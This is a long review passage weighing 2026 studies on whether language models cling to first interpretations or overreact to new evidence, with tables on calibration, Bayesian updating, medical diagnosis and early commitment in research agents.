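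Kumaran and colleagues tested several explanations for why the model tends to keep an answer it can see. If it were just copying its earlier answer, it would also copy a wrong one. They therefore gave it an easy task, picking the even number out of two, and replaced its answer with the wrong number. The model changed that answer 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent when they left its own answer in place. In another test, they told the model that the answer came from a different model. Seeing the answer then made little difference: the model changed it in 33.2 per cent of cases when it was visible and 31.3 per cent when it was hidden.

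*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) supports this last result with six more recent open models, which were up to 26 per cent more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. A model may therefore be less likely to revise a comparison it proposed than one from a user's message, though nobody has tested this with analogies.

These experiments also found the opposite error, which weakens an otherwise strong case that models hold on to their first reading. When the adviser disagreed and the first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule justified, compared with about 1.1 times when the adviser agreed. An adviser with 60 per cent accuracy should reverse a choice only if the model's confidence in it is below 0.60, but Gemma usually changed its answer unless its confidence was above 0.92.

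The next table compares the models' confidence in their first answers with the confidence Bayes' rule would give those answers. Positive numbers mean too much confidence and negative numbers too little.

| Model | No advice, answer hidden | No advice, answer visible | Adviser disagrees, answer hidden | Adviser disagrees, answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.001 | 0.210 | −0.300 | 0.086 |
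| Gemma 3 27B | −0.079 | 0.144 | −0.338 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o | −0.154 | 0.136 | −0.312 | −0.250 |

The last column, where the model can see its earlier answer and has just received evidence against it, is closest to the situation of a model whose first analogy has been challenged. Gemma 3 12B revised slightly too little there, the 27B version revised about the right amount, and GPT-4o revised far too readily. GPT-4o abandoned its answer in 83.8 per cent of these cases, almost as often as when it could not see the answer (87.9 per cent). The rise in confidence is well established in these models, but it doesn't necessarily make them slow to revise.

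These results have limited application because the models are old and the conversations lasted only two turns. They also involve an adviser who flatly disagrees. Models may defer to such an adviser but be much less affected by a hospital report that fits SARS better than influenza without explicitly contradicting their first reading.

### Early settling and premature commitment

A model might settle on a reading before its answers show it. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of this in models' activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. They had Llama 3.1 70B answer 100 questions, ten times each, by searching documents step by step. For each question, they measured how similar the activations were across the ten runs at the fourth step. When the activations were more similar, the number of steps tended to vary less between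 runs, with a correlation of −0.35. They found the same pattern in two other models and on a second set of questions.

This shows that runs can become alike well before they finish, but premature commitment also requires a model to settle on a reading before the evidence can distinguish it from its rivals, in a way that blocks later revision. Runs that find the same documents ought to become alike, which explains much of the result. Once Mehta and Datta controlled for the text the runs had retrieved, the correlation nearly disappeared. It was also absent on the hard questions (−0.02), where one would most expect premature commitment to cause errors. Activations were about as similar on questions the model consistently got wrong as on those it consistently got right.

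Mehta and Datta acknowledge that their measure detects only stability, and that they never observed a run in which the model failed to change course when the evidence should have made it do so. When they told the model partway through a run to commit to a strategy, its runs varied 28 per cent less than when they inserted neutral text of the same length, but were no more accurate. Despite its title, the paper offers little support for the view that models hold on to a first reading for too long.

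*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested revision more directly by withdrawing the reason for an answer. In the simplest task, a model has to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has priority, so the model chooses B. The user then withdraws B's priority. The model should keep its answer if B also has the highest score and change it if someone else does.

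Park and colleagues tested ten open models on this task and on adapted versions of three other benchmarks. bAbI involves keeping track of a changing situation, while FOLIO and ProofWriter involve logical deduction. The table shows average accuracy after the withdrawal, first when the models answered directly and then when they gave a brief reason.

| Task | Answer should stay, direct | Answer should change, direct | Answer should stay, with reason | Answer should change, with reason |
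|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |
| bAbI | 64.5% | 56.4% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 30.9% | 81.3% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 28.6% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

Models that held on to their answers would do well when the answer should stay the same and badly when it should change. The models showed this pattern only on bAbI, and only when they answered directly. Elsewhere they tended to abandon answers that were still correct. In the priority task, every model had answered the original question correctly, so a model could have scored 100 per cent on the cases where nothing should change by repeating its answer.

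In another experiment, Park and colleagues blocked the last token of the prompt from drawing on the model's earlier answer. If that answer had been making revision harder, blocking it should have raised accuracy in cases where the model needed to change its answer. Instead, accuracy in those cases fell by between 1 and 2 points on three of the tasks and by 16.4 points on bAbI. This is weak evidence because the information could still have reached the output by other routes, but it gives no sign that the earlier answer made revision harder.

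A model may take a message that withdraws a fact as a hint that it should change its answer. Evidence about a real event seldom comes with such a hint. The comparison between Fort Dix and 1918 also rested on several findings, so it might still have been the best one available if a laboratory had retracted one of them. Judging by these results, a model could well drop the comparison too soon.

### Getting a model to let go

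Lin and colleagues tried several ways of removing an outdated reading. In one, which they call rollback, they told the model after the clarification to discard its earlier assumptions and start again from the corrected request. Success rose from 17.5 to 27.5 per cent, and the contamination score fell from 0.100 to zero. That a single instruction could do this suggests the model does not hold on to its first reading very strongly.

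They also compared four ways of handling the ambiguous request.

| Policy | Committed to a wrong reading | Contamination score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 40.0% | 1.20 |
| List assumptions, then answer | 27.3% | 0.82 |
| Ask a question first | 0% | 0.40 |
| Resolve the ambiguity, then write the answer afresh | 0% | 0 |

The last policy, which Lin and colleagues call two-phase answering, worked best. But the supplementary tests, including rollback, had only 200 trials in total, and the researchers do not present any of these prompts as a general solution.

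These remedies would be harder to apply to a novel event. A user can say what "review" meant, but nobody knows in the first week of an outbreak which past outbreak it will resemble. Rollback has a similar problem, because someone has to know that the first reading was wrong before telling the model to discard it. A model could wait for more evidence before naming a comparison, but a health department may need a forecast before that evidence arrives.

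A different approach, based on Bayes' rule, is to keep several comparison classes and adjust their probabilities. Lin and colleagues tested a crude version by asking models to list several hypotheses. This method had the highest contamination score in that comparison, 1.029, against 0.177 for an ordinary conversation. Some of the difference may be an artefact, since an answer that lists several readings is likely to mention the wrong one. The effect on success was inconsistent. When the number of hypotheses went from one to five, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate rose from 4.7 to 19.1 per cent, while Flash's fell from 22.6 to 5.0 per cent. A model that lists several hypotheses must still lower the probability of any that the evidence contradicts, and the prompt did not make it do so.

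Replacing the conversation with a summary raised the success rate from 43.2 to 48.7 per cent, but it also raised the contamination score from 0.177 to 0.228. A running record of only the current interpretation had a still higher contamination score, 0.295. In a separate check, 62.5 per cent of summaries presented an open question as though the user had settled it, although only 5 per cent gave the wrong reading. Notes on an outbreak could likewise present a tentative comparison with the 1918 flu pandemic as settled.

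In Park and colleagues' experiments, instructing models to review the remaining evidence improved accuracy by an average of only 3.2 points when the answer should stay the same and 1.9 points when it should change. Further training on examples of the same task improved accuracy by 31.5 to 53.2 points, depending on the task, when the answer should stay the same. But models trained on the priority task improved by only 2.0 to 6.0 points on such cases in the other three tasks.

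A developer could also present the model's first analogy as the user's, or delete it before the next report arrives. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that presenting a model's answer as the user's improved calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, by up to 26 per cent without retraining. But when Kumaran and colleagues hid the first answer, the unwarranted confidence disappeared and all three models whose confidence they could measure gave contrary advice far too much weight.

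## The case that models move too far on new evidence

In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, models gave too much weight to an invented adviser who flatly disagreed with them. Several studies from 2026 report a similar fault with ordinary evidence, such as the results of laboratory experiments. On this view, a model abandons its first interpretation too easily because that interpretation rests on general knowledge from training, while a new report in the context contains specific details and gets more weight than it deserves. A model that had compared an outbreak with the 1918 flu pandemic would drop the comparison at the first report that did not fit, even if that report was weak.

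Some of the evidence for this view comes from much stronger models than those in EvolveCast, and two of the studies follow a model's probabilities through ten or more rounds of evidence. Neither this evidence nor the evidence on the other side involves named analogies.

### Choosing experiments

In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7) to find the best candidate in each of seven chemical and biological datasets using a limited number of experiments. In one task, the model looked for the reaction conditions with the highest yield among 1,728 combinations of ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst and changes how it behaves), base, solvent, temperature and concentration. It proposed five combinations at a time for ten rounds and saw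 the results after each round. The researchers took the results from published data instead of running the reactions.

A chemist's expectations about a new reaction come largely from similar reactions, so this task is closer to reasoning by comparison than most tests of updating are. To find out how much the models relied on such expectations, Akke and colleagues wrote three versions of each prompt:

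- The default version described the task in full and gave every ingredient its real name and chemical properties.
- The alias version kept the properties but replaced the names with labels such as "ligand_1", so a model could reason about chemistry but not recall what it had read about a particular compound. (Amino acids kept their names, because models could easily identify them anyway.)
- The blind version removed the chemistry. The options became car brands, trees and birds, and the model had to maximise an unknown function.

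Another model, GPT-5-mini, then read 13,484 reasoning traces, the text a model writes before it answers. For each option, it estimated the probability the first model assigned to that option being in the best combination. The analysis covered six of the seven datasets because the options in the seventh were not suited to separate probabilities.

Akke and colleagues tested whether these probabilities moved too much by comparing their movement with the fall in uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probabilities, and uncertainty is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. Suppose there are two options and the probability of the first rises from 0.50 to 0.80. The movement is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, and the uncertainty falls from 0.50 to 0.32, which is also 0.18. If the probability then returns to 0.50, the total movement doubles to 0.36, but the uncertainty is back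 to 0.50. A rational reasoner sometimes has to reverse like this, but on average its movement equals the fall in its uncertainty. If movement is greater than that on average, it is a sign of overreaction.

All five models changed their probabilities too much, in all three versions of the prompt and at every step. The Martingale score, which Akke and colleagues corrected for measurement noise, also showed this. High probabilities tended to fall and low ones to rise, which is the opposite of entrenchment. The first results moved the probabilities about three times as far as later ones did, and Akke and colleagues infer that they overrode most of the models' initial expectations. A large first step can be justified, since a reasoner with no data has the most to learn, but here the movement exceeded the reduction in uncertainty.

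The probabilities that GPT-5-mini reported were clearly overconfident, and either the models or GPT-5-mini could have caused this. If GPT-5-mini exaggerated each opinion, it would also have exaggerated the swings between them. Akke and colleagues found the same overreaction when they repeated the analysis with probabilities inferred from the models' choices. But the prompt asked for new combinations in every round, so the models may have changed their choices without changing their opinions.

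Akke and colleagues say that their results rule out entrenchment. That may hold on average, but in one case GPT-5.4 kept favouring a familiar ligand despite the evidence. The best ligand for the reaction with 1,728 combinations was CgMe-PPh. A much better-known ligand, X-Phos, appears 435 times in two large collections of training text, where CgMe-PPh does not appear. With real names in the prompt, GPT-5.4 chose X-Phos in 63.3 per cent of its selections and CgMe-PPh in 5.6 per cent. In the blind version, where it could not recognise either, the figures were 12.3 and 48.5 per cent. It sometimes described CgMe-PPh as promising to explore but then did not try it.

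GPT-5.4's first impression seems to have persisted, perhaps less because the model ignored evidence than because it collected too little. A model that rarely tests an option gets few results that could change its assessment of that option. People following an outbreak receive most reports whether or not they ask for them, but a model that runs its own searches could keep a poor analogy because it rarely looks for evidence that would challenge it.

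Another familiar name had a weaker effect. When the prompt named the enzyme TrpB, which suggests the amino acid tryptophan, the models chose tryptophan for 6.5 per cent of positions in the first round, compared with 4.8 per cent when the prompt left the name out. Over all ten rounds the difference was no longer statistically significant, although the models never completely stopped choosing tryptophan, which was a poor choice.

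### Swinging beliefs and narrow choices

The models' choices were much more conservative than their probabilities. Akke and colleagues counted how many ingredients or settings differed between each proposal and the nearest combination already tested. The models' proposals were closer to past experiments than those of every statistical method compared, except one that changes a single component of the best combination so far. Yet 92 per cent of the reasoning traces mentioned exploring. Telling the models to consider every candidate did not significantly change how widely they explored.

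A model can overreact to results and still choose a narrow range of experiments, because how far it changes its estimates is separate from what it tests next. Suppose the first round includes one good result with ligand A and one bad result with ligand B, at different temperatures. A model might rate A as almost certainly better, although the temperature could explain the difference. It then tries A with a new solvent. If that fails and a variation on B succeeds, it switches to favouring B. Its assessment of the two ligands has changed twice, but every experiment has been a small variation on one already in the prompt. According to Akke and colleagues, both habits arise because the models base their reasoning on the results in the prompt and seldom look beyond them.

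They tested this explanation by removing the list of past results, though the models could still get recommendations for new candidates from a statistical tool that had learned from those results. The models' choices became more varied and more consistent with their stated intention to explore. The researchers had also removed a filter from the tool, but a further test on two of the models showed that removing the list accounted for the changes. Performance did not clearly improve or worsen. The reported changes concern the models' choices, so it is unclear whether their probabilities also became steadier.

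The same explanation may account for an awkward earlier result. In 2025 Gupta and colleagues reported that models did no worse at this sort of task when the researchers shuffled the outcomes among the experiments, as if the evidence had no effect on them. Akke and colleagues point out that shuffling leaves the same combinations in the prompt, so a model that stays close to those combinations would search in much the same places. That is plausible, but it also means the models' strong reactions to each outcome were not helping them much.

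### Up to sixteen results

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked models for probabilities directly, so no other model had to interpret their answers. Their test, EDB-Bio, uses hypotheses from three areas of biology. One hypothesis might be that a certain drug raises the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. The experiment that settled the question supplies the correct answer and is hidden from the model. The model sees results from other experiments. Some are closely related, such as tests of the same drug in different cells, and others are irrelevant. Half of the hypotheses are true.

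To study updating, Igoe and colleagues took 256 hypotheses from each area and recorded the models' probability for each hypothesis with zero, one, two, and so on up to 16 results. Each forecast came from a separate prompt, so the models could not see their earlier answers. The researchers converted every change in probability into decibans and grouped changes of similar size. For each group, they calculated how much the actual odds of a hypothesis being true differed from the odds when the forecast had barely changed, comparing only forecasts that had started from similar probabilities. The slope of the line plotting these actual differences against the models' changes shows whether the changes were the right size.

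A slope of 1 means that a model moved as far as the outcomes justified, and a slope above 1 means that it underreacted. Suppose a model moves from 50 to 91 per cent, a change of 10 decibans. If its slope is 0.5, the outcomes justified a change of only about 5 decibans, so it should have stopped at 76 per cent.

Every model had a slope below 1. The lowest was 0.13, for the open model Qwen3 when it answered without reasoning first. At that slope, a model that moved from 50 to 91 per cent should have moved only to 57. The highest was 0.89, for a version of Qwen3 that Igoe and colleagues had trained on the task, and this was the only slope statistically compatible with 1. The two frontier models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, fell in between.

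Some of the frontier models' apparent overreaction could be noise. These models generate their words partly at random, so they can give two different probabilities for the same evidence, and the test counts the difference as an update. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that this lowers the slope. But noise cannot be the whole explanation, because another trained version of Qwen3, which always gives the same probability for the same prompt, still had a slope of only 0.41.

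Another finding seems to contradict the claim that Claude Opus 5 overreacts. After all 16 results, its forecasts had moved towards the right answer by an average of only 1.39 decibans, the least of any model. A shift of that size would move a forecast from 50 to 58 per cent.

The slope measures the size of each change and excludes the occasions when the forecast stayed the same. The 1.39 decibans is a net figure, after changes in the wrong direction are subtracted from changes in the right one. For example, if four results move the forecast for a true hypothesis by +5, −4, +3 and −2.6 decibans, the probability goes from 50 per cent to 76, 56, 72 and finally 58. The forecast has moved 14.6 decibans in total and finished 1.4 decibans closer to the truth.

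A model would behave like this if it reacted to results that had little to do with the hypothesis. In the drug tests, more than a third of the results were deliberately irrelevant. Opus 5 also gave unusual weight in those tests to a summary of the drug's effects on all genes, and less to results for the gene in question. The evidence as a whole justified more movement, since one of the trained versions of Qwen3 moved 3.65 decibans towards the truth and made much better forecasts. Opus 5 probably overreacted to individual results but learned too little from all of them together.

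Models that move further do not always forecast better. Untrained Qwen3 without reasoning moved furthest towards the truth on average, by 4.37 decibans, but made the worst forecasts.

Igoe and colleagues also tested whether a result's position mattered by placing the same strong supporting result first, fourth, seventh or tenth among ten. In a separate test, they paired a supporting result with an invented opposite of equal size. The effect of the pair should equal the sum of their separate effects. The table shows how far the models departed from these standards, along with their Brier scores. Answering 50 per cent every time would give a Brier score of 0.25.

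| Model | Extra influence when the result comes first (decibans) | Error in combining opposite results (decibans) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, without reasoning | +0.69 | 7.54 | 0.334 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.20 | 2.87 | 0.297 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | 0.26 | 0.288 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | 1.55 | 0.277 |

Neither frontier model gave extra weight to evidence that came first, which counts against the idea that models rely too heavily on their earliest information. Opus 5 gave it 0.27 decibans less, a difference of under two percentage points for a forecast near 50 per cent. The test did not include a first reading that the model had written itself, the condition in which Kumaran and colleagues found unwarranted confidence.

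### Coins and film ratings

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, adapted the poker-chip experiments of the 1960s for seven open models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters. In the simplest task, a model learns that a coin has an unknown bias, sees 100 flips one at a time, and predicts the next flip after each. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to the answer "heads". If every possible bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability is

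(heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2)

After three heads in four flips, this is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. After 75 heads in 100 flips, it is 0.75.

The models usually moved in the right direction. The smaller ones often stayed too close to 0.5, while the larger ones frequently moved well past the correct value, towards 0 or 1. If size has the same effect elsewhere, it could help explain why small models seem to underreact in tests and larger ones seem to overreact.

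The wording of the question could also explain this result. Samanta and colleagues asked the models to predict the next flip, not to state the chance of heads. Once it is clear that a coin favours heads, the best prediction is heads every time. A larger model may have put nearly all its probability on "heads" because that was clearly the best answer, even if its estimate of the coin's bias was less extreme. Samanta and colleagues accept that the form of a question can affect the probabilities they measure.

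Another task in the same paper is more like choosing a comparison class. A model saw 50 film ratings from an unknown user, judged which of four types the user was, and predicted the user's rating of another film. The larger models gave the correct type more probability than the smaller ones did, but less than Bayes' rule would have. That is closer to underreaction, although the Bayesian calculation used details about each type that the models did not have.

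The largest Llama model was better than the smallest at identifying the type but worse at predicting the rating. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match with Bayes' rule and 100 is the worst possible score, the largest model scored 45.4 for its probabilities of the four types, against 61.4 for the smallest. For the predicted rating, the largest scored 53.0 and the smallest 28.1. A model could likewise choose a better comparison for an outbreak and make a worse forecast from it.

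In a medical task, models rated how urgently patients needed care on a four-level scale. Even when patients described their symptoms accurately, the models misclassified between 54 and 95 per cent of the "urgent" cases, often as emergencies. The larger models also tended to downgrade patients who needed only observation to "routine". These final judgements fit a tendency towards extremes, but they do not show which piece of evidence moved a model too far.

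### How much a symptom matters

Medical schools use script concordance tests to assess how well people judge the weight of new evidence. Each question describes a patient, suggests a diagnosis and adds a new finding. The person taking the test rates how the finding changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), and examiners compare the rating with those of experienced doctors. For example, a fast heartbeat should not make a blood clot in the lung seem much more likely, because fever and dehydration also cause a fast heartbeat. Someone who overreacted to findings would choose −2 and +2 too often and zero too rarely.

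*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used such tests, written from 194 real emergency cases. Each case listed three to five possible diagnoses and revealed findings in stages. Eight models rated the findings and ranked the diagnoses at every stage. Their agreement with the doctors' ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The doctors' ratings were themselves an uncertain standard, since two doctors working independently gave the same rating only 52.6 per cent of the time.

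When the models also saw a doctor's explanation of why each finding did or did not matter, agreement rose to between 0.72 and 0.81. The explanations contained no new facts about the patient, so much of the models' difficulty was in judging how important each finding was. But overrating and underrating a finding both lower the agreement score, so the score cannot show which mistake was more common.

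The number of nonzero ratings is only weak evidence of overreaction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reacted to many more findings when it reasoned before answering, giving 737 nonzero ratings compared with 418 without reasoning. Its agreement with the doctors did not improve (0.65 with reasoning and 0.66 without), and its ratings contradicted its own ranking of the diagnoses more often. GPT-5.2 showed no such increase, giving 323 nonzero ratings with reasoning and 354 without.

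The models' top diagnosis also became less accurate as findings accumulated. Mehandru and colleagues suggest that early mistakes carried over into later rankings. But seven of the eight models chose the correct final diagnosis more often when they worked through the stages than when they received all the findings at once. GPT-5.2 with reasoning, for instance, was right in 70.1 per cent of cases when it worked in stages and 61.9 per cent when it received everything at once. The fall in accuracy across stages may instead have occurred because later decisions were harder.

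### Dropping a good comparison too soon

No past event matches a new one in every detail, so as reports accumulate, some will not fit even the best analogy. A model that overreacts to each of these reports will eventually abandon that analogy. An astronomer who reacted the same way would have rejected Newton's theory when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, but the cause was the gravity of Neptune, which had not yet been discovered.

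The reasoner in the invented outbreak who gave every report double its proper weight would have a slope of 0.5. That reasoner almost ruled out influenza after the first report. A health department following such a forecast might cancel its vaccine orders, then have to place them again after the second report.

A model can overreact to new evidence and still name the same analogy. If a report should lower the probability of influenza from 0.95 to 0.80 and a model lowers it to 0.60, the model will still name influenza. Overreaction is most likely to make a model drop a sound analogy when that analogy has only a small lead over the alternatives, as it often does in the first weeks of a novel event.

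If Akke and colleagues' finding about narrow choices carries over to analogies, a model might switch repeatedly between influenza and SARS because earlier messages mentioned both, and never propose a third disease that fits the reports better. The frequent switching would make the model look open to new evidence.

Akke and colleagues cite card-drawing experiments in which people moved too far on weak evidence and not far enough on strong evidence, and others in which language models also overreacted to weak evidence. A model with both faults might drop a sound analogy because of one doubtful case report, then keep the replacement despite a laboratory result that should have ruled it out.

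## The case that models revise well unless made to answer early

Keeping a wrong comparison and dropping a good one too soon are both misjudgments of the evidence, but some researchers put more of the blame on the procedure. They think models can usually reach the right reading once they have the evidence, and that problems arise when models are made or allowed to answer before then. A model that compared an outbreak with the 1918 flu pandemic after one report could still correct itself, but it would be safer to wait for more reports before asking for a comparison.

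### Asking the question first or last

The main evidence for this view comes from medical diagnosis. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, built a test called MINT from 1,035 written cases, most of them exam questions. They divided each case into short pieces, about nine on average, with a single kind of information in each, such as symptoms, family history or laboratory results. Eleven models then received the pieces one at a time under two conditions:

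- **Question first.** The model sees the question and the possible answers before it learns anything about the patient. Its instructions are to wait until it has enough information. It can answer at any stage and change its answer later.
- **Question last.** The model sees the same pieces in the same order, but the question comes only at the end, so it answers once.

Splitting the cases into pieces did little to reduce accuracy in itself. When Fang and colleagues rejoined the pieces in a single message, average accuracy was within a percentage point of its level on the original text.

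Fang and colleagues report that when the question came first, models gave over 55 per cent of their first answers within the first two turns. The timing varied widely between models. In cases with nine turns, GPT-5-mini first answered after 3.7 turns on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 after 6.5. Med42-70B, a model adapted for medicine, nearly always guessed from the question and the options alone.

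The table gives results for MedQA, the largest of the five sources, with 600 cases. The accuracy figures leave out cases in which a model never answered.

| Model | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Correct when asked last | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 20.0% | 1.7% |
| o4-mini | 76.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% | 18.9% | 1.7% |
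| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 93.2% | 91.2% | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.4% | 88.8% | 86.0% | 30.9% | 3.5% |
| Med42-70B | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% | 34.2% | 4.3% |
| MedGemma 4B | 31.8% | 32.4% | 57.0% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 31.1% | 29.4% | 39.0% | 17.6% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36.2% | 29.8% | 50.2% | 9.6% | 16.0% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that models do worse when they receive a case in stages more because they commit too early than because they lack diagnostic skill. They point out that commercial models changed wrong answers to right ones up to 10.6 times as often as the reverse.

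That ratio is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that ignored its earlier answers and started afresh at each stage would also have a high ratio, because it would be right more often with the whole case than with part of it. The gap between GPT-5-mini's first and last answers doesn't indicate a fault either, since even a perfect reasoner would do worse after three pieces of a case than after nine.

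A more informative test compares a model's final answer after it has answered early with its answer when asked only at the end. The first four models in the table did about equally well either way, so their early answers did no lasting harm and did not prevent them from revising.

The other four did lose accuracy by answering early. Qwen2.5 3B was right about half the time when asked last, but less than a third of the time when it had already given an answer. The small models also failed in opposite ways. MedGemma 4B changed its answer in only 8.4 per cent of cases, although more than two thirds of its first answers were wrong. OLMo-2 7B changed its answer in 93 per cent of cases and finished slightly less accurate than it started. The claim that answering early blocks an ability to revise therefore fits weak models better than strong ones.

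Letting a model wait also risks getting no answer. When the question came first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no answer in 21.7 per cent of the MedQA cases, even after it had seen all the information, compared with 2 per cent when the question came last. If the unanswered cases count as failures, its final accuracy with the question first falls from 93 to 73 per cent. A health department that told a model to wait for enough evidence might never get a forecast.

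### Early forecasts of real events

A model's first answer also seems to do little harm in forecasting. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, forecast 230 events at several dates each. The models could search only news published by each date. In one condition they started afresh each time, and in another they first read a notebook containing their previous assessment, the evidence for it and the questions they had left open.

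The notebook improved the Brier scores of six models and worsened those of the other six. From the first third of an event to the last, the average score improved from 0.670 to 0.606 without the notebook and from 0.671 to 0.612 with it. These questions often had more than two possible outcomes, so the scale differs from the one used earlier. Giving every outcome equal probability scored 0.771. Forecasts improved most when a lot of new evidence had appeared.

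The same figures count against the claim that models revise *well*. Over the same period, prices on Polymarket, where people bet on these events, improved from 0.597 to 0.438, more than twice as much as the models did. The traders may have had information that was missing from the news archive, but early answers cannot explain the models' shortfall, since models that started afresh also fell short.

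Revision may also get worse as an interaction goes on. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), a study of games in which players lack some of the information, reports that models update roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but that the correlation between their updates and the correct ones weakens over time. GPT-5-mini showed no such decline on MedQA, where it corrected 16.7 per cent of its answers when cases came in four pieces and 19.2 per cent when they came in sixteen.

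### Evidence that triggers an answer

Some kinds of evidence make a model answer sooner. Fang and colleagues took the 249 MedQA cases with laboratory results, divided each into ten turns, and moved the results to turn 2, 5 or 10. When the results came at turn 2, GPT-5-mini gave its first answer at that turn in 75 per cent of cases. The figure was 88 per cent for diseases that doctors diagnose mainly from such tests and 45.5 per cent for other diseases, where answering that early is harder to justify.

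When the results came at turn 5, only 13.9 per cent of first answers came at that turn, and when they came at turn 10, only 8.3 per cent did. Part of this fall is unavoidable, because a model that has already answered cannot give a first answer later.

Fang and colleagues' results give little support to their recommendation to hold back striking evidence until later, or to their warning of a loss of accuracy of up to 23.3 per cent. GPT-5-mini answered sooner but no less accurately, as its first answers were right 77 to 78 per cent of the time wherever the laboratory results appeared. The 23.3 figure appears to reflect the timing of the question, since it matches the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on its first answer when the question came first (69.1 per cent) and its accuracy when the question came last (92.4 per cent), with the results at turn 10 in both cases.

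This experiment also produced the strongest evidence against the idea that capable models always recover. With the laboratory results at turn 10, Claude Sonnet 4.6's final answer was right 71.1 per cent of the time, compared with 92.4 per cent when it was asked last. GPT-5-mini recovered fully in the same cases, from 77.1 to 96.8 per cent. It is unclear why Claude recovered in the main test but not here. It may have settled on an answer by turn 10 and given the last result too little weight.

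The order of evidence can affect final beliefs in other tasks too. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), language models estimated an unknown function from data points that arrived one at a time. A model's final estimate could depend on the order of the points, while a standard statistical method gave the same estimate in any order. Nobody chooses the order of reports in an outbreak. If the first striking report is of a death, a model may name a comparison then, even if the death reveals little about how the disease will spread.

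### Blocking a commitment before it spreads

Unlike answers in MINT, the early conclusions an agent reaches while writing a research report affect its later work. The agent chooses searches to follow them up and drafts paragraphs that depend on them. In *DEEPREWIND*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) tried to stop agents from committing too soon. They added DeepRewind to Open Deep Research, a program in which a language model searches the web and writes a report with citations. DeepRewind records the agent's evidence, claims, hypotheses, plans and drafts, and how these depend on one another.

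Before the agent accepts a conclusion, GPT-4o predicts how doing so would change the record. DeepRewind then scores the conclusion from 0 to 1 on how far it would narrow the competing hypotheses, how much contrary evidence it would set aside, and how much work the agent would have to redo if it were wrong. It combines the scores as follows:

risk = average of the three scores × (1 − chance that later research would expose an error)

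DeepRewind blocks the conclusion if the risk is above 0.35, or if the evidence for and against it is strong and almost evenly balanced. The agent can then look for more evidence or reword the claim.

Suppose an agent is about to base a report on the comparison with 1918, and the scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, an average of 0.77. If its planned research has a 50 per cent chance of exposing an error, the risk is 0.38 and DeepRewind blocks the conclusion. If the chance is 70 per cent, the risk is 0.23 and the agent can go ahead, because it is likely to find out if the conclusion is wrong.

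When DeepRewind accepts a conclusion, it also records what would overturn it: contrary evidence from a reliable source, strong enough to bring belief in the claim below 0.5. This is a mechanical answer to Alexander's question. If such evidence appears, DeepRewind withdraws the conclusion and marks the plans and drafts that depend on it as out of date, but keeps findings that have independent support. Lin and colleagues tried a less selective rollback in conversations, telling the model to discard all its earlier assumptions.

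Abaskohi and colleagues tested how much the starting point mattered. They had a model list five rival answers to each research question and rank them by plausibility. The agent, running on GPT-4o, then started from the most plausible answer, the least plausible one, or a single claim drawn from the question. The table shows the rate of premature commitment, which they define as the share of accepted conclusions that later evidence in the same run overturned. It also shows recall, the share of expected findings that appeared in the final report, for one of their two sets of tasks.

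| Starting belief | Premature, ordinary agent | Premature, with DeepRewind | Recall, ordinary agent | Recall, with DeepRewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single claim | 31.7% | 13.1% | 16.2% | 19.6% |
| Most plausible answer | 24.0% | 8.5% | 17.5% | 20.5% |
| Least plausible answer | 46.4% | 20.2% | 12.9% | 17.9% |

A poor starting belief nearly doubled the rate of premature commitment compared with a good one. DeepRewind cut the rate by more than half in each case. The average of the three rows fell from 34.0 to 13.9, which matches the 59.1 per cent reduction that Abaskohi and colleagues report. But even with DeepRewind, an agent with a poor starting belief committed prematurely more than twice as often as one with a good starting belief.

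The definition of premature commitment is also imperfect. A conclusion can be reasonable when the agent accepts it and still turn out to be wrong. In the invented outbreak, for example, SARS was the best comparison after the first report. Under this definition, an agent that never looked for contrary evidence would have no premature commitments. Recall is therefore a useful check, and it rose in every row.

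Nearly all of the reduction came from blocking. With blocking alone, the rate for the single claim fell from 31.7 to 14.5 per cent, while with rollback alone it was 31.2 per cent. Rollback could hardly have lowered this rate much, since it happens only after the evidence has overturned a conclusion. It did improve the reports, so the agent could make use of a correction, but blocking improved them more. Recall rose from 16.2 per cent to 17.8 per cent with rollback alone and to 19.0 per cent with blocking alone.

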